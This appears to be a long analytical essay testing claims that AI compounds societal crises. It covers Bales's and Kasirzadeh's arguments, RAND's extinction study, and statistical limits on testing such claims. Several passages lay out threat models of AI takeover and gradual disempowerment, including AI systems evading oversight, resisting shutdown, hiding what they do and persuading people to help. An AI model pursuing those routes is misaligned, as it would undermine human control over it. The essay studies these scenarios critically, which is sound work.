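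This premise is the easiest to accept, because Bales needs only some of the harms to occur. His evidence on hacking has also become stronger. He described AI's hacking skills as rudimentary, which was no longer true by the time of Claude Mythos Preview. His evidence on disinformation was weaker, and he acknowledged that such campaigns had probably had little effect on elections so far.

The number of harms depends partly on how an analyst divides them. Bales pointed out that someone could count Monday's disinformation and Tuesday's as separate harms, and he asked only for a division that is natural and useful. This choice affects the premise about interaction, because two harms can interact only if the analyst counts them separately.

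One objection is that AI may help defenders more than attackers. Two of Murray and colleagues' nine cybercrime models showed lower expected damage with AI, though for reasons that made the result doubtful. Bales accepted that AI might make computer systems more secure overall, but set this aside because he was interested in cases where things go badly wrong. He could reply that better cyber defence would not prevent unemployment or the concentration of power. The objection can therefore remove some harms from his list, but it would have to succeed against several very different ones to defeat the premise.

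### Losing the capacity to respond

Some pairs of harms could plausibly make each other worse. Hackers could steal the knowledge needed to make a weapon, which would help the weapon spread. People who feel left behind by inequality might more readily believe disinformation. But seven harms form 21 pairs, and each pair would need its own evidence. Bales relied mainly on a more general mechanism, in which some harms weaken society's ability to deal with all the others.

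Suppose, with invented numbers, that society normally prevents 90 per cent of the damage a new problem could do. A problem that could do 100 units of damage then does 10. If unemployment and disinformation lower the share prevented to 80 per cent, the damage doubles to 20 units, both for this problem and for every other problem of that size.

Bales described four ways AI could reduce this capacity. The first is weakening the social contract. He drew on Peter Turchin, who studies historical cycles of unrest, and on the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. In broad terms, rising inequality leads more people to seek a place in the elite, both to escape relative poverty and to gain power. Some who cannot get in try to overthrow the elite, with support from others whom inequality has alienated. The resulting unrest or coup attempts weaken the state.

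Institutions can also become exhausted. Covid used so much of Britain's medical, scientific and administrative capacity that its hospitals had little to spare at the peaks. Frequent disasters may leave people too tired or defeatist to use the resources they still have. Institutional exhaustion has the clearest evidence of these mechanisms, since staff and beds already in use cannot help with a second emergency.

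Wealth may protect the people with the most power to act. Someone who can pay for a private hospital is less affected when a public one closes, and someone in a gated community is less affected by riots. Bales argued that such people would be less aware of AI's harms and have less reason to address them. But a private hospital may run on the same software as a public one, and a virus can spread into a gated community. Elites would probably remain exposed to the harms that spread most widely, so this mechanism seems weakest for a global catastrophe.

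Finally, people have to agree that a problem exists before they can act on it together. Disinformation can give them false beliefs or make them distrust accurate reports, and AI is also changing society so fast that it is hard to stay informed.

These effects could form a loop. Bales imagined disinformation disrupting society and raising unemployment, which would alienate people and make them more open to disinformation. He considered such loops most worrying when each round adds nearly as much harm as the last. As with the earlier formula for two linked risks, the total harm then depends on a number nobody has measured, in this case the ratio of each round's harm to the last.

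### Interactions that reduce harm

Harms can also offset one another. In Bales's example, a dramatic AI accident leads to careful regulation, which limits other harms from AI. He conceded that a full account would have to include such effects, but expected harmful interactions to dominate in the scenarios he wanted to understand.

Interactions that raise a risk and interactions that lower it could nearly cancel out. Suppose there are ten interactions, and five of them each multiply a risk by 1.3. An analyst who counts only these five will conclude that the risk rises to 3.7 times its original level. If the other five each cut the risk by a quarter, all ten together lower it by about 12 per cent. If they each cut it by only a fifth, the risk rises by about 22 per cent. A small error about the protective interactions can therefore change whether the risk appears to rise or fall, and leaving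 them out can make a small overall effect look like a large increase.

Bales acknowledged that AI could also increase society's capacity directly if governments used it in their institutions and infrastructure. In the invented example, raising the share of damage prevented from 90 to 95 per cent would halve the damage from every problem. *Artificial Intelligence in the polycrisis*, a preprint that examines 14 self-reinforcing social and environmental problems, finds that AI strengthens such problems but could also counteract them, for instance by improving information gathering.

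One reply is that people may lose the capacity AI gives them when they need it most. An expert on food and water security told Schön and colleagues that over-reliance on any one technology reduces resilience, which comes from having a variety of crops, techniques and tools. Schön and colleagues also warned that using AI can cause communities to lose local knowledge they would need in a crisis.

This reply is strong but not conclusive. Suppose society prevents 95 per cent of damage while its AI works and only 50 per cent while the AI is down. The average would fall below the original 90 per cent only if the AI were down more than a ninth of the time. But an AI that failed much less often could still do harm if cyberattacks or power cuts tended to disable it during the worst crises.

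### Three paths to an existential catastrophe

Bales dropped his assumptions for the final premise because they describe how the period begins, and he wanted to know what could follow.

On his first path, power becomes extremely concentrated as a few people, companies or countries receive most of AI's benefits and use them to gain more power. Surveillance and autonomous weapons help autocrats keep control, while disinformation and a weakened society make them harder to stop. If this lasted long enough, humanity could permanently lose the chance of a much better future.

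This path requires a state strong enough to control its population, whereas the argument about interaction depends on states becoming weaker. Bales replied that AI could weaken some states and strengthen others, or first weaken a state, making an authoritarian coup possible. That removes the contradiction but makes the model harder to test, because both rising and falling state capacity would fit it.

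In another scenario, people gradually hand over control without any AI seizing it. Groups that delegate decisions to AI outcompete those that do not, until AI systems make most of the important decisions. Many of these systems would serve one company or country at everyone else's expense. They might also pursue targets that are easy to measure instead of what people value. For example, an AI that maximises economic output might choose a highly polluting industrial policy that does nothing for human wellbeing. By then, people might lack the skills, the shared understanding or the incentive to change course.

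Sienicki and Sienicki pointed out that delegation alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may still be able to overrule the systems, replace them or reform the institutions that use them. Anyone who claims that the loss would be permanent has to explain why all of these remedies would fail. Bales offered reasons, including that any group that stops using AI would be at a competitive disadvantage. But governments sometimes limit competition through treaties and regulation, so he would also need to show that these would not work.

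The remaining path is a deliberate takeover by AI systems, which Bales argued would be easier in a society already damaged by other harms. If AI systems already held most of the power, they would need less ability to seize the rest, and a divided society would be slower to notice and resist. He mentioned a proposed historical parallel, that the Spanish conquered much of South America more easily than North America because power in South America was concentrated in fewer hands. He also accepted several reasons to doubt that a takeover would happen, including that AI may never be capable enough or eager enough for power.

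According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. They would need to become much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting attempts to shut them down. They might need to improve less if society were weakened, but Bales did not estimate how much less.

Bales came closest to describing a threat multiplier only in a footnote, where he mentioned that lower capacity could leave society more vulnerable to a pandemic or nuclear war. His three main paths end with AI or its owners dominating the world. He also wrote that people could lose control to AI systems without a polycrisis, although a polycrisis would make this more likely. If competition alone would cause that loss of control, evidence for this path would not be evidence that interacting harms matter.

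### Slow erosion and a final trigger

Bales's first two paths could lead to catastrophe without any single moment of disaster. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) described a gradual process that ends with such a moment. She contrasted this accumulative hypothesis with a decisive one, in which a superintelligent AI abruptly causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In the standard thought experiment, such an AI is told to make as many paperclips as possible and takes over the world's resources to do so. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

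Kasirzadeh treated Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who popularised the paperclip example, as a representative of the decisive view, but Bostrom also considered gradual risks. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) noted in *Gradual Disempowerment* that his 2002 list of existential risks included a slow "whimper", in which evolution erodes humanity's potential or core values. Kasirzadeh's main addition was an account of how ordinary social harms from AI could build up and interact.

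She illustrated it with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and the world economy has split into rival blocs. Attackers then use AI to shut down power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash the financial markets, riots follow, and mistrust prevents governments from working together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

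The trigger in this scenario is much larger than the hypothesis requires. Kasirzadeh argued that a modest disturbance could bring down a society that had become fragile enough, but an attack that leaves billions of people without power would be a disaster for a healthy society too. To show what the years of erosion contributed, she would need to compare this scenario with the same attack on a resilient society and with a much smaller attack on the fragile one. Without those comparisons, the scenario doesn't show how much of the damage comes from the erosion and how much from the attack.

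Stopping one dangerous AI could avert the catastrophe under the decisive hypothesis, but under the accumulative hypothesis another trigger may soon follow. If a fragile society faces a shock sufficient to cause collapse every two years on average (an invented rate), preventing half of these shocks would delay the expected collapse by only two years. Kasirzadeh therefore recommended central control over the most advanced AI, and separate bodies that monitor different sectors and share warnings about accumulating harm.

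Such monitoring would need a way to measure accumulated harm. Kasirzadeh compared accumulating AI harms to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together change the climate. Scientists can measure the concentration of those gases, but no common unit exists for adding lost jobs to lost trust. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) extends the idea to people's everyday use of AI, where harm could build up without any single event clearly breaking a rule. The paper presents its scenario as an illustration, not as evidence.

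### Why most crises pass

Societies have often recovered from crises that struck close together. Food production, for example, recovered quickly after the food, fuel and financial crises of 2007–08. Kasirzadeh considered a stronger objection, that whole civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity or its prospects. She replied that the modern world is far more connected, so a local collapse can quickly become global, and gave the spread of Covid as an example.

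Covid shows how fast a crisis can spread, but it did not cause civilisation to collapse, so it also supports the objection. Kasirzadeh still needs a reason to expect recovery to fail everywhere.

Harm accumulates only if it arrives faster than society repairs it. Suppose AI adds *d* units of damage a year, and society repairs a share *r* of the existing damage each year. The damage stops growing when repairs match new harm, at a level of

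d / r

If a society suffers one unit of new damage a year and repairs 20 per cent of its accumulated damage annually, the total never exceeds 5. If collapse becomes possible at 10, this society stays safe however long the disruptions continue. With repairs of only 2 per cent a year, the total heads towards 50 and passes 10 in the twelfth year. If AI doubled the damage in the first society and halved its rate of repair, the total would head towards 20 instead of 5. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a long list of AI harms is not enough to establish the accumulative hypothesis without evidence about how quickly societies recover.

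Bales can reply differently, because his paths do not require a collapse. A society can restore its power supply after a blackout, but it may be unable to remove a government that watches everyone. Dictatorships have ended before, so he has to explain why AI would make a surveillance state last. Autonomous weapons are part of an answer, since a dictator who has them depends less on soldiers who might refuse orders. But they would not prevent rivalry within the ruling group or defeat by another country.

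### How hard it would be to kill everyone

In May 2025, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, described its results in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of three began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove it using scenarios involving nuclear war, disease and climate change.

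The researchers concluded that even launching all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. They could not rule out extinction through engineered diseases, but AI would somehow have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would still leave some places habitable, but secret industrial production of much more powerful greenhouse gases might leave none. They considered this a possible exception to their hypothesis, although they were unsure what part AI would play.

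Vermeer wrote that none of these extinction scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need the goal of killing everyone, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep running after its human maintainers had died. This is a strong objection to any claim that compounding crises would lead to extinction, because a polycrisis can happen without anyone trying to kill everyone.

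This objection is weaker against Bales, whose main paths mostly involve people surviving without control over their future. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly separated extinction from irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, and required separate evidence for each. But a broad definition of catastrophe can make the claim too easy to satisfy. Boudreaux, a speaker at a panel reported by The Debrief, counted the loss of "meaningful human activity" as an existential risk. People living through such a loss could disagree about whether it had happened, which is not true of extinction.

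The RAND report also offers some support for the compounding argument. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as acknowledging that an attacker might combine several methods, and that survivors of a collapse would be "far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe". Studying each method alone could therefore underestimate the danger of a sequence. However, the passage concerns people who have already survived a drastic fall in population, and it does not explain how unemployment, disinformation and cyberattacks would cause that fall.

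The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to raise awareness of such risks, made two further criticisms in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argued that an advanced AI need not limit itself to the three methods RAND studied. It also argued that taking control of a society requires far less killing than extinction does, and cited the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people and led a country of nine million to surrender. An AI in control, the group argued, could then cause extinction at any later time.

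The example shows that a small amount of violence can be enough to win control, though the German army had already invaded the Netherlands. But German control ended within five years, largely because outside armies defeated the occupiers. An AI that controlled the whole world would face no outside army, but gaining that much control would be far harder than forcing one small country to surrender.

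### What a search for the worst cases can establish

Bales deliberately left out AI's benefits because he expected harm to dominate in the scenarios where AI goes most severely wrong. This is a reasonable way to look for dangers, but a list of possible dangers isn't enough to calculate the chance of a catastrophe.

AI could raise existential risk overall even if it usually lowers it. Suppose the risk without AI is 1 per cent. In nine out of ten possible futures, AI's benefits dominate and the risk halves, while in the tenth its harms compound and the risk rises to 10 per cent. The average risk is then 1.45 per cent, higher than without AI. But if the bad outcome has only a one in fifty chance, the average is 0.69 per cent, lower than without AI. Bales described how the bad future could come about but did not estimate how likely it is, so his argument is consistent with both cases.

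An optimist could use the same method to reach the opposite conclusion, by describing a future in which AI detects epidemics early, repairs software and helps governments work better, with each benefit making the others easier to achieve. If she set the harms aside, she too would show only that such a future is possible, not what AI's net effect would be. Bales recognised that a full evaluation of his model would have to consider whether AI's benefits would prevent the harms. He thought it plausible that they would not, but lacked the space to argue this.

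He also did not claim to have shown that anyone should act on the risk. If further work supported action, he suggested limiting the concentration of power and protecting society's ability to think about its problems and work together to address them. Governments could do some of this without knowing AI's net effect, because spare hospital beds and reliable public information are useful whether or not a crisis involves AI. Slowing AI is a harder decision because it would also delay AI's help with defence and recovery. Vermeer opposed a complete halt on similar grounds, arguing that people should not give up AI's benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe.

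## Why compound-risk claims are hard to test

It would take centuries of records to test whether AI makes the worst disasters more frequent or makes them compound, and even then the records might not show what AI had contributed. Some obstacles are statistical, and their size is easy to calculate. Others come from how people word their claims, and better wording would remove them.

### Too few disasters

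Suppose that a certain kind of disaster strikes a country once every 50 years on average, and that AI doubles the rate to once every 25 years. (Both rates are invented.) A statistician wants to detect the change by counting disasters. By convention, she accepts a 5 per cent chance of reporting a rise that hasn't happened, and wants an 80 per cent chance, called the test's power, of detecting a real doubling.

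If disasters strike independently, the count over T years follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its average. The square root of the count is easier to work with, because its standard deviation is about one half whatever the average. This square root should be close to √(0.02T) without AI and √(0.04T) with it. To limit false alarms to 5 per cent, she sets her threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the first value. For 80 per cent power, the second value has to be another 0.842 standard deviations above the threshold. The two values must therefore be 2.487 standard deviations apart, and each standard deviation is one half:

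√(0.04T) − √(0.02T) = 2.487 / 2

0.0586 × √T = 1.243

T ≈ 450 years

If AI doubled the rate of a disaster that otherwise happens once every 50 years on average, an analyst would expect eighteen disasters in 450 years instead of nine. She would conclude that the rate had risen if she counted fifteen or more. This assumes that she already knows the old rate exactly. If she has to estimate it from records, she needs about 900 years of records from before AI and another 900 with it.

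The wait depends on how common the event is and how much AI changes its rate.

| Event | AI's effect on the rate | Years of records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster, once in 50 years | Raises it by a fifth | About 8,500 |
| Disaster, once in 50 years | Doubles it | About 450 |
| Disaster, once in 50 years | Multiplies it by ten | About 17 |
| Minor failure, five a year | Doubles it | About 2 |

Researchers can test claims about very large effects within a working lifetime, and claims about minor failures within a few years. But a rise in minor failures is evidence about disasters only if the same causes produce both. Pooling records from 50 countries would also help, because nine years would yield 450 country-years of data. However, this assumes that disasters in different countries are independent, which people who worry about compounding shocks doubt.

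### Interactions need more data

Unlike claims about frequency, claims about compounding imply that AI does more harm when another crisis is under way. To test this, a researcher has to measure AI's effect both during another crisis and without one, then compare the results. Estimating such a difference can take 16 times as much data as estimating an average effect (Gelman, 2018, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*).

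In a hypothetical study of cyberattacks on hospitals, half the attackers use AI, and half the attacks in each group happen during an epidemic. AI adds $1.5 million to the average loss in ordinary weeks and $2.5 million during an epidemic. Its average effect, which statisticians call the main effect, is $2 million. The interaction is the difference between the effect during an epidemic and the effect in ordinary weeks, $1 million.

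To estimate the main effect, the researcher compares two halves of the data. If N is the number of attacks and σ is the standard deviation of the losses within each group, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is 2σ/√N. To estimate the interaction, she compares four quarters of the data, with a standard error of 4σ/√N. The interaction is half as large as the main effect and its standard error is twice as large, so it is four times as hard to distinguish from chance. Standard errors shrink only with the square root of the sample size, so she needs 4², or 16, times as many attacks.

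A study with 80 per cent power to detect the main effect would have only 10 per cent power to detect this interaction. If researchers ran many such studies, the few that found a statistically significant interaction would overestimate its size more than threefold on average, because only an unusually large estimate would be statistically significant.

The factor of 16 depends on the assumption that the interaction is half the size of the main effect. Gelman considered this a useful starting point, but some of his readers saw no reason to expect it. He gave other cases in a follow-up post (Gelman, 2023). The researcher would need four times the data if AI added $1 million in ordinary weeks and $3 million in epidemics, but no extra data if it added nothing in ordinary weeks and $4 million in epidemics. The claim that AI is harmful only in a crisis is therefore much easier to test than the claim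 that it is somewhat more harmful in one.

Real records would rarely divide so evenly. If only a tenth of the attacks happened during epidemics, the factor of 16 would rise to about 44. Researchers can reduce this problem by collecting more records from crisis weeks.

### Ordinary weeks and the worst weeks

Rather than wait for two systems to fail together, some analysts study how they behave in ordinary times. This can mislead them badly. For example, if two neighbouring hospitals share a single ambulance service, each patient taken to one does not go to the other, so in ordinary weeks one tends to be quiet when the other is busy. An analyst with records from such weeks would conclude that the two hardly ever overflow together, but an epidemic would fill both. Analysts can also overestimate the joint risk. The share prices of two banks may move together on most days because both follow the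 market, even though each bank is most likely to collapse through some fraud of its own.

Correlation, the usual measure of how closely two things move together, is an average over all weeks, and nearly all weeks are ordinary. To estimate from it how often two hospitals have their worst weeks together, an analyst has to assume a formula. The most common choice is the normal distribution. With a correlation of 0.5, if one hospital is having a week among its worst 10 per cent, the chance that its neighbour is too is 32 per cent. For the worst 1 per cent of weeks, the chance falls to 13 per cent. Another formula could give similar results for ordinary weeks but put that last figure at 30 per cent.

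Twenty years of weekly records would not settle which formula is right. In that time, each hospital would have about ten weeks in its worst 1%. The first formula predicts that, on average, one of these would also be among the other hospital's worst weeks, and the second predicts three. An analyst who found two would have no good reason to prefer either formula. She would do better to ask what causes the worst weeks, and whether the same cause, such as an epidemic among staff, would affect both hospitals.

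### Nowhere without AI

Active Site's laboratory trial included a group of novices without AI, which showed what people could do unaided. Nobody can set up a similar comparison for the world, because AI reached most countries within a few years, while wars, government debt and the climate were also changing.

Suppose the number of serious cascading failures rises from 10 a year to 16 after AI becomes common. If other changes over the same period would have raised it to 14 on their own, AI added two failures a year. If they would have lowered it to 8, AI added eight. A before-and-after comparison gives six in either case.

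For smaller harms, researchers can compare places or times with different access to AI. For example, an AI company might block a technique that some gangs use. Suppose that attacks using it then fall from 40 a month to 25, while other attacks fall from 60 to 54. If attacks using the technique would have fallen by the same proportion as the others without the block (a tenth, to 36), the block prevented 11 attacks a month. If they would have fallen by the same number (six, to 34), it prevented nine. The choice between adding and multiplying matters here too, but either estimate is far better than one made without a comparison.

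Gangs could bias the comparison by switching to the other kind of attack, which would make the block look more effective than it was. This approach also cannot test the largest claims, because a global catastrophe affects every country and leaves none for comparison.

### A technology that changes during the study

The 450-year calculation also assumes that AI's effect stays constant, but AI may change greatly before even a two-year study ends.

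METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives one measure of the pace of AI progress. METR times skilled people on software and research tasks, then finds the length of task that an AI system completes with about a 50% success rate, which it calls the system's time horizon. The time horizon of the most advanced systems has doubled repeatedly, but the estimated doubling time depends on where the trend line starts.

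| Trend since | Doubling time | Growth over a two-year study |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 13-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 48-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 300-fold |

Researchers planning a two-year study in January 2026 could have expected AI's time horizon to grow between 13-fold and 300-fold before they finished. Both figures are extrapolations, so each holds only if its trend continues.

The figures also depend on which tasks METR uses. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days with its earlier set and 89 days with the new one. The new set has 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. Its best estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the new, larger set as nearly saturated, meaning the best systems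 could already do almost all of it.

Growth in the time horizon is also a poor guide to growth in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and finds that tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for these systems than tasks that take people two minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore required a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

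The full title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that AI was still improving exponentially at some tasks but remained weaker at those requiring judgement. When METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argued that the length of research task AI can complete in real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend suggests.

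None of these figures measures harm. An AI system that can work alone for longer may help a gang a great deal, or hardly at all if the gang's main difficulty is collecting ransoms. A finding that AI barely affected attacks in 2025 is weak evidence about its effect in 2027, and a finding of a large effect may reflect a weakness that defenders have since fixed.

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by studying things that change more slowly than AI, such as how many beds hospitals keep free or how long they take to restore their records. For the rest, Kolt and colleagues warned that by the time people understand AI's capabilities and their consequences, it may be too late to intervene. They compared this to a pandemic, in which border closures work best before anyone has complete information. The Federation of American Scientists suggested that policymakers ask what evidence would support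 or challenge any claimed risk, and whether that evidence will arrive in time.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Programmers spent years correcting software that could not handle the year 2000. Little went wrong on the day, and people have argued ever since about whether the work was necessary.

Any successful warning about AI could be hard to tell from a false alarm. Suppose a forecaster warns that a region has a 20 per cent chance of a crippling cyberattack this winter, which good preparation would cut to 2 per cent. The region prepares, and the winter passes quietly. A quiet winter had a 98 per cent chance if she was right, and the same chance if the risk was only 2 per cent with or without preparation. It is therefore not evidence for either view, although she may take credit for it and her critics may call her an alarmist.

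Regions that ignored the warning would provide better evidence. If 40 similar regions did nothing, there should be about eight crippling attacks among them if she was right, and probably one or none if she was wrong. Researchers would have to check that the regions were similar, since some may have ignored her because their defences were already good. They could also count the attacks that the new defences blocked. Both tests are possible only if she states the risk with and without preparation, as she did here, because a single figure could mean either.

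Warnings can also bring about what they predict. If an official announced that an AI-assisted attack was about to ruin a particular bank, customers might rush to withdraw their money, and the bank might fail even if no attack took place. Kolt and colleagues used the term "performative prediction" for forecasts that influence their own outcomes.

### Claims that nothing could refute

Someone who believes that AI makes crises compound can say after a calm year that the crisis has not come yet, and can count any crisis as confirmation. Because no outcome would change this person's mind, the claim is not being tested.

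Calm years should count against the claim that AI multiplies risk, but how much depends on the size of the claimed effect. Suppose that, without AI, a disaster strikes on average once every 50 years. A decade then has an 82 per cent chance of passing without one. If AI doubles the rate, the chance falls to 67 per cent, so a calm decade is only slightly surprising. A person who began with even odds on the doubling should afterwards put it at 45 per cent, and someone who predicted it can fairly answer that the disaster has not happened yet. That answer is much weaker from someone who predicted a tenfold increase, because the chance of a calm decade would then be only 14 per cent, and a person who began with even odds on that claim should lower its probability to about one in seven.

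Crises deserve the same treatment. One disaster in the decade should raise confidence in the doubling from 50 to about 62 per cent, which is support but hardly proof. The support disappears if the believer would have accepted any of a dozen other crises instead. (Choosing cases because a crisis occurred there has also caused trouble in research on climate and conflict.)

Searching for interactions gives researchers even more freedom. If none of the 21 pairs among Bales's seven harms interacted, a researcher who tested each pair independently, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm per test, would still have a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one apparent interaction. Gelman warned against designing a study to find a main effect, failing to find it, and then using interactions to rescue the study.

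A refutable version of the claim might say that, in 400 named hospitals over the next three years, AI will add at least $1 million more to the average loss from a cyberattack when over 95 per cent of beds are full than when under 85 per cent are. The figures are invented, but the claim fixes the outcome, the places, the period, the scale and the size of the effect. Before seeing the data, a researcher also has to settle:

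- which uses of AI count, and how investigators will establish that attackers used it

- how much data to collect
- which result would show that the claim is wrong

People can easily overlook whether a study has enough data to detect an interaction between risks. If a study has 10 per cent statistical power and finds no interaction, people who believe there is one can reasonably ignore the result, because the study would probably have found none even if they were right.

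Researchers can write a plan like this for many of the links between AI and a global catastrophe, but not for the whole path. Each step needs its own evidence, as Sienicki and Sienicki argued, so proof that AI helps criminals find software flaws would leave most of Bales's argument untested. Refuting one link would also leave other pathways open.

### Why a good fit to the past is not enough

Validation means checking a model's claims against evidence not used to build it. Some scientists think the word implies more certainty than such a check can provide. Bredehoeft and Konikow (1993), in *Ground-water models*, agreed with the philosopher Karl Popper that evidence can disprove a scientific theory but never prove it. They worried that the public would assume a "validated" model was correct.

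A year later, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) developed the argument in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*. They wrote mainly about models of groundwater and rock chemistry, when officials needed to judge whether a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada would be safe. Such models describe open systems, in which people know the inputs only partly and things outside the model can affect the result, so a match with the data does not prove the model true. Similarly, if a colleague says she will stay at home when it rains, finding her at home does not show that it is raining.

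More than one model can fit the same data. In the invented simulation of two shocks, the epidemic and the cyberattack together cost $9 million without AI. A model that adds their separate losses predicts $7 million. If a region has only ever had one shock at a time, both models fit its records equally well, and their predictions differ only for the compound case. Errors can also cancel out. A model with twice as many gangs as actually exist, each half as successful, gives the right number of attacks but could still be badly wrong about the effect of arresting one gang.

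Modellers often try to guard against this by tuning a model to one part of the data and checking it against the rest. Oreskes and colleagues objected that the check usually fails and that modellers then adjust the model again, so they end up tuning it to the second part of the data too. They also cited a review of five cases in which researchers compared a groundwater model's forecasts with what later happened. None of the five models had made accurate forecasts. Typically, either the modellers had misunderstood the system or conditions had changed in ways they did not expect. In several cases they had tuned the model to a short record that did not cover the range of natural conditions. AI and the people who use it change faster than groundwater, so a model of AI and compounding shocks is unlikely to do better on a few years of data.

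Not all scientists have accepted this view. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, described a field in which some said that models could be validated, some that they could only be invalidated, and some that validation was impossible. Weather forecasting suggests a more hopeful answer, because although the atmosphere is an open system, forecasters learn how far to trust their models by checking them every day. Oreskes and colleagues accepted that a model becomes more credible, though never certain, as it matches more numerous and varied observations. A model of compounding shocks could earn some credibility this way, by correctly predicting hospital closures, payment failures and recovery times in several countries.

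They thought models were most useful for exploring "what if" questions and showing where people most need data. The feedback formula for two linked risks is useful in this way because it shows how much depends on the share of stress passed on.

### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

Governments want to know how worried to be, and experts usually answer with a probability. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that nobody can calculate the odds of human extinction through AI from past events, because no past event is similar enough. *Dark Speculation* (2025) adds that nobody can fully list the events that need a probability.

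In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposed separating what experts know from what they do not. He asked readers to imagine a six-sided die of which they have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Belief, Lohn's term for the evidence that the next roll will show a star, is one side in six, or 17 per cent. Because two sides are known to be blank, at most four could have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 67 per cent. The gap between the two figures is ignorance about the three unseen sides.

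Someone who wants a single probability could assume the hidden sides are like the visible ones and say one in three. In general, Lohn divided the evidence for an event by the total evidence for and against it. The table applies this to the die and to two imaginary experts who both put the probability of a catastrophe at 25 per cent.

| | Evidence for (Belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
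|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star on the die | 17% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| First expert | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Second expert | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 25% |

Two experts may both put the chance of a catastrophe at 25 per cent for different reasons. One claims to know everything relevant and thinks a catastrophe fairly unlikely, while the other knows almost nothing and can barely rule it out. A government that heard only the figure would think they agreed.

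The method can also show what people disagree about. Lohn cited a study in which one group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1 per cent and another put it at 25 per cent. In principle, both groups could have had the same Belief, 0.05 per cent, and differed only in how much evidence they saw against a catastrophe. Other answers in the study suggested that their Beliefs differed too, but nobody had asked the questions needed to confirm this. For claims about compounding shocks, the method would show whether sceptics have evidence that societies recover or have only not seen evidence that they fail.

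The probability of one in three came from an assumption about the hidden sides. Someone who thought each hidden side equally likely to have a star or be blank would say 42 per cent. The method makes the need for an assumption clear but doesn't show which one to choose. Combining experts' estimates also requires choosing a rule. Lohn took two experts, one 15 per cent certain of a catastrophe and the other 20 per cent, and assigned the rest of each expert's certainty to there being none. One standard rule gave a combined Plausibility of about 4 per cent, and another gave 32 per cent. He acknowledged that such varied results were an important shortcoming, and that Belief and Plausibility, like probabilities, were "attempts to quantify the unknowable".

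Wide ranges are also hard to use in decisions. If a catastrophe would cost $1 billion, the second expert's Belief would justify spending up to $1 million to prevent it, and her Plausibility would justify up to $997 million. Forecasts given as wide ranges are also hard to score. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* defends probabilities partly because they make forecasters accountable. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred separate events a 10 per cent chance and thirty of them happen, she was probably wrong. If she gives each a Belief of 5 per cent and a Plausibility of 80 per cent, almost any number from five to eighty would fit her forecast. Lohn advised policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for the event and against it.

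## Indirect tests: climate and conflict, historical crises, simulations and forecasts

Researchers have tested the claim that climate change multiplies the risk of conflict more than any other threat-multiplier claim, so their work is a good guide to what a test of AI would need. They cannot rerun history without global warming, and the same limit applies to AI, but they have still estimated how much climate change raises the risk of conflict and revised those estimates as evidence came in.

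### Comparing a place with itself

Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2013), in *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict*, brought together 60 studies of how temperature and rainfall affect violence, from domestic assaults to civil wars. They did not want to compare hot countries with cold ones, which also differ in wealth, history and much else. They therefore used studies that compared each place with itself at different times, and reanalysed the data from some studies that had not done so. The basic model is

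conflict = β × climate + place effect + year effect + error

The place effect covers everything about a location that stays the same, such as its terrain or colonial history. The year effect covers whatever happened everywhere at once, such as a jump in world food prices. β then measures how much conflict changes when a place is hotter or wetter than usual. Weather suits this method because neither conflict nor most of its other causes can affect the weather.

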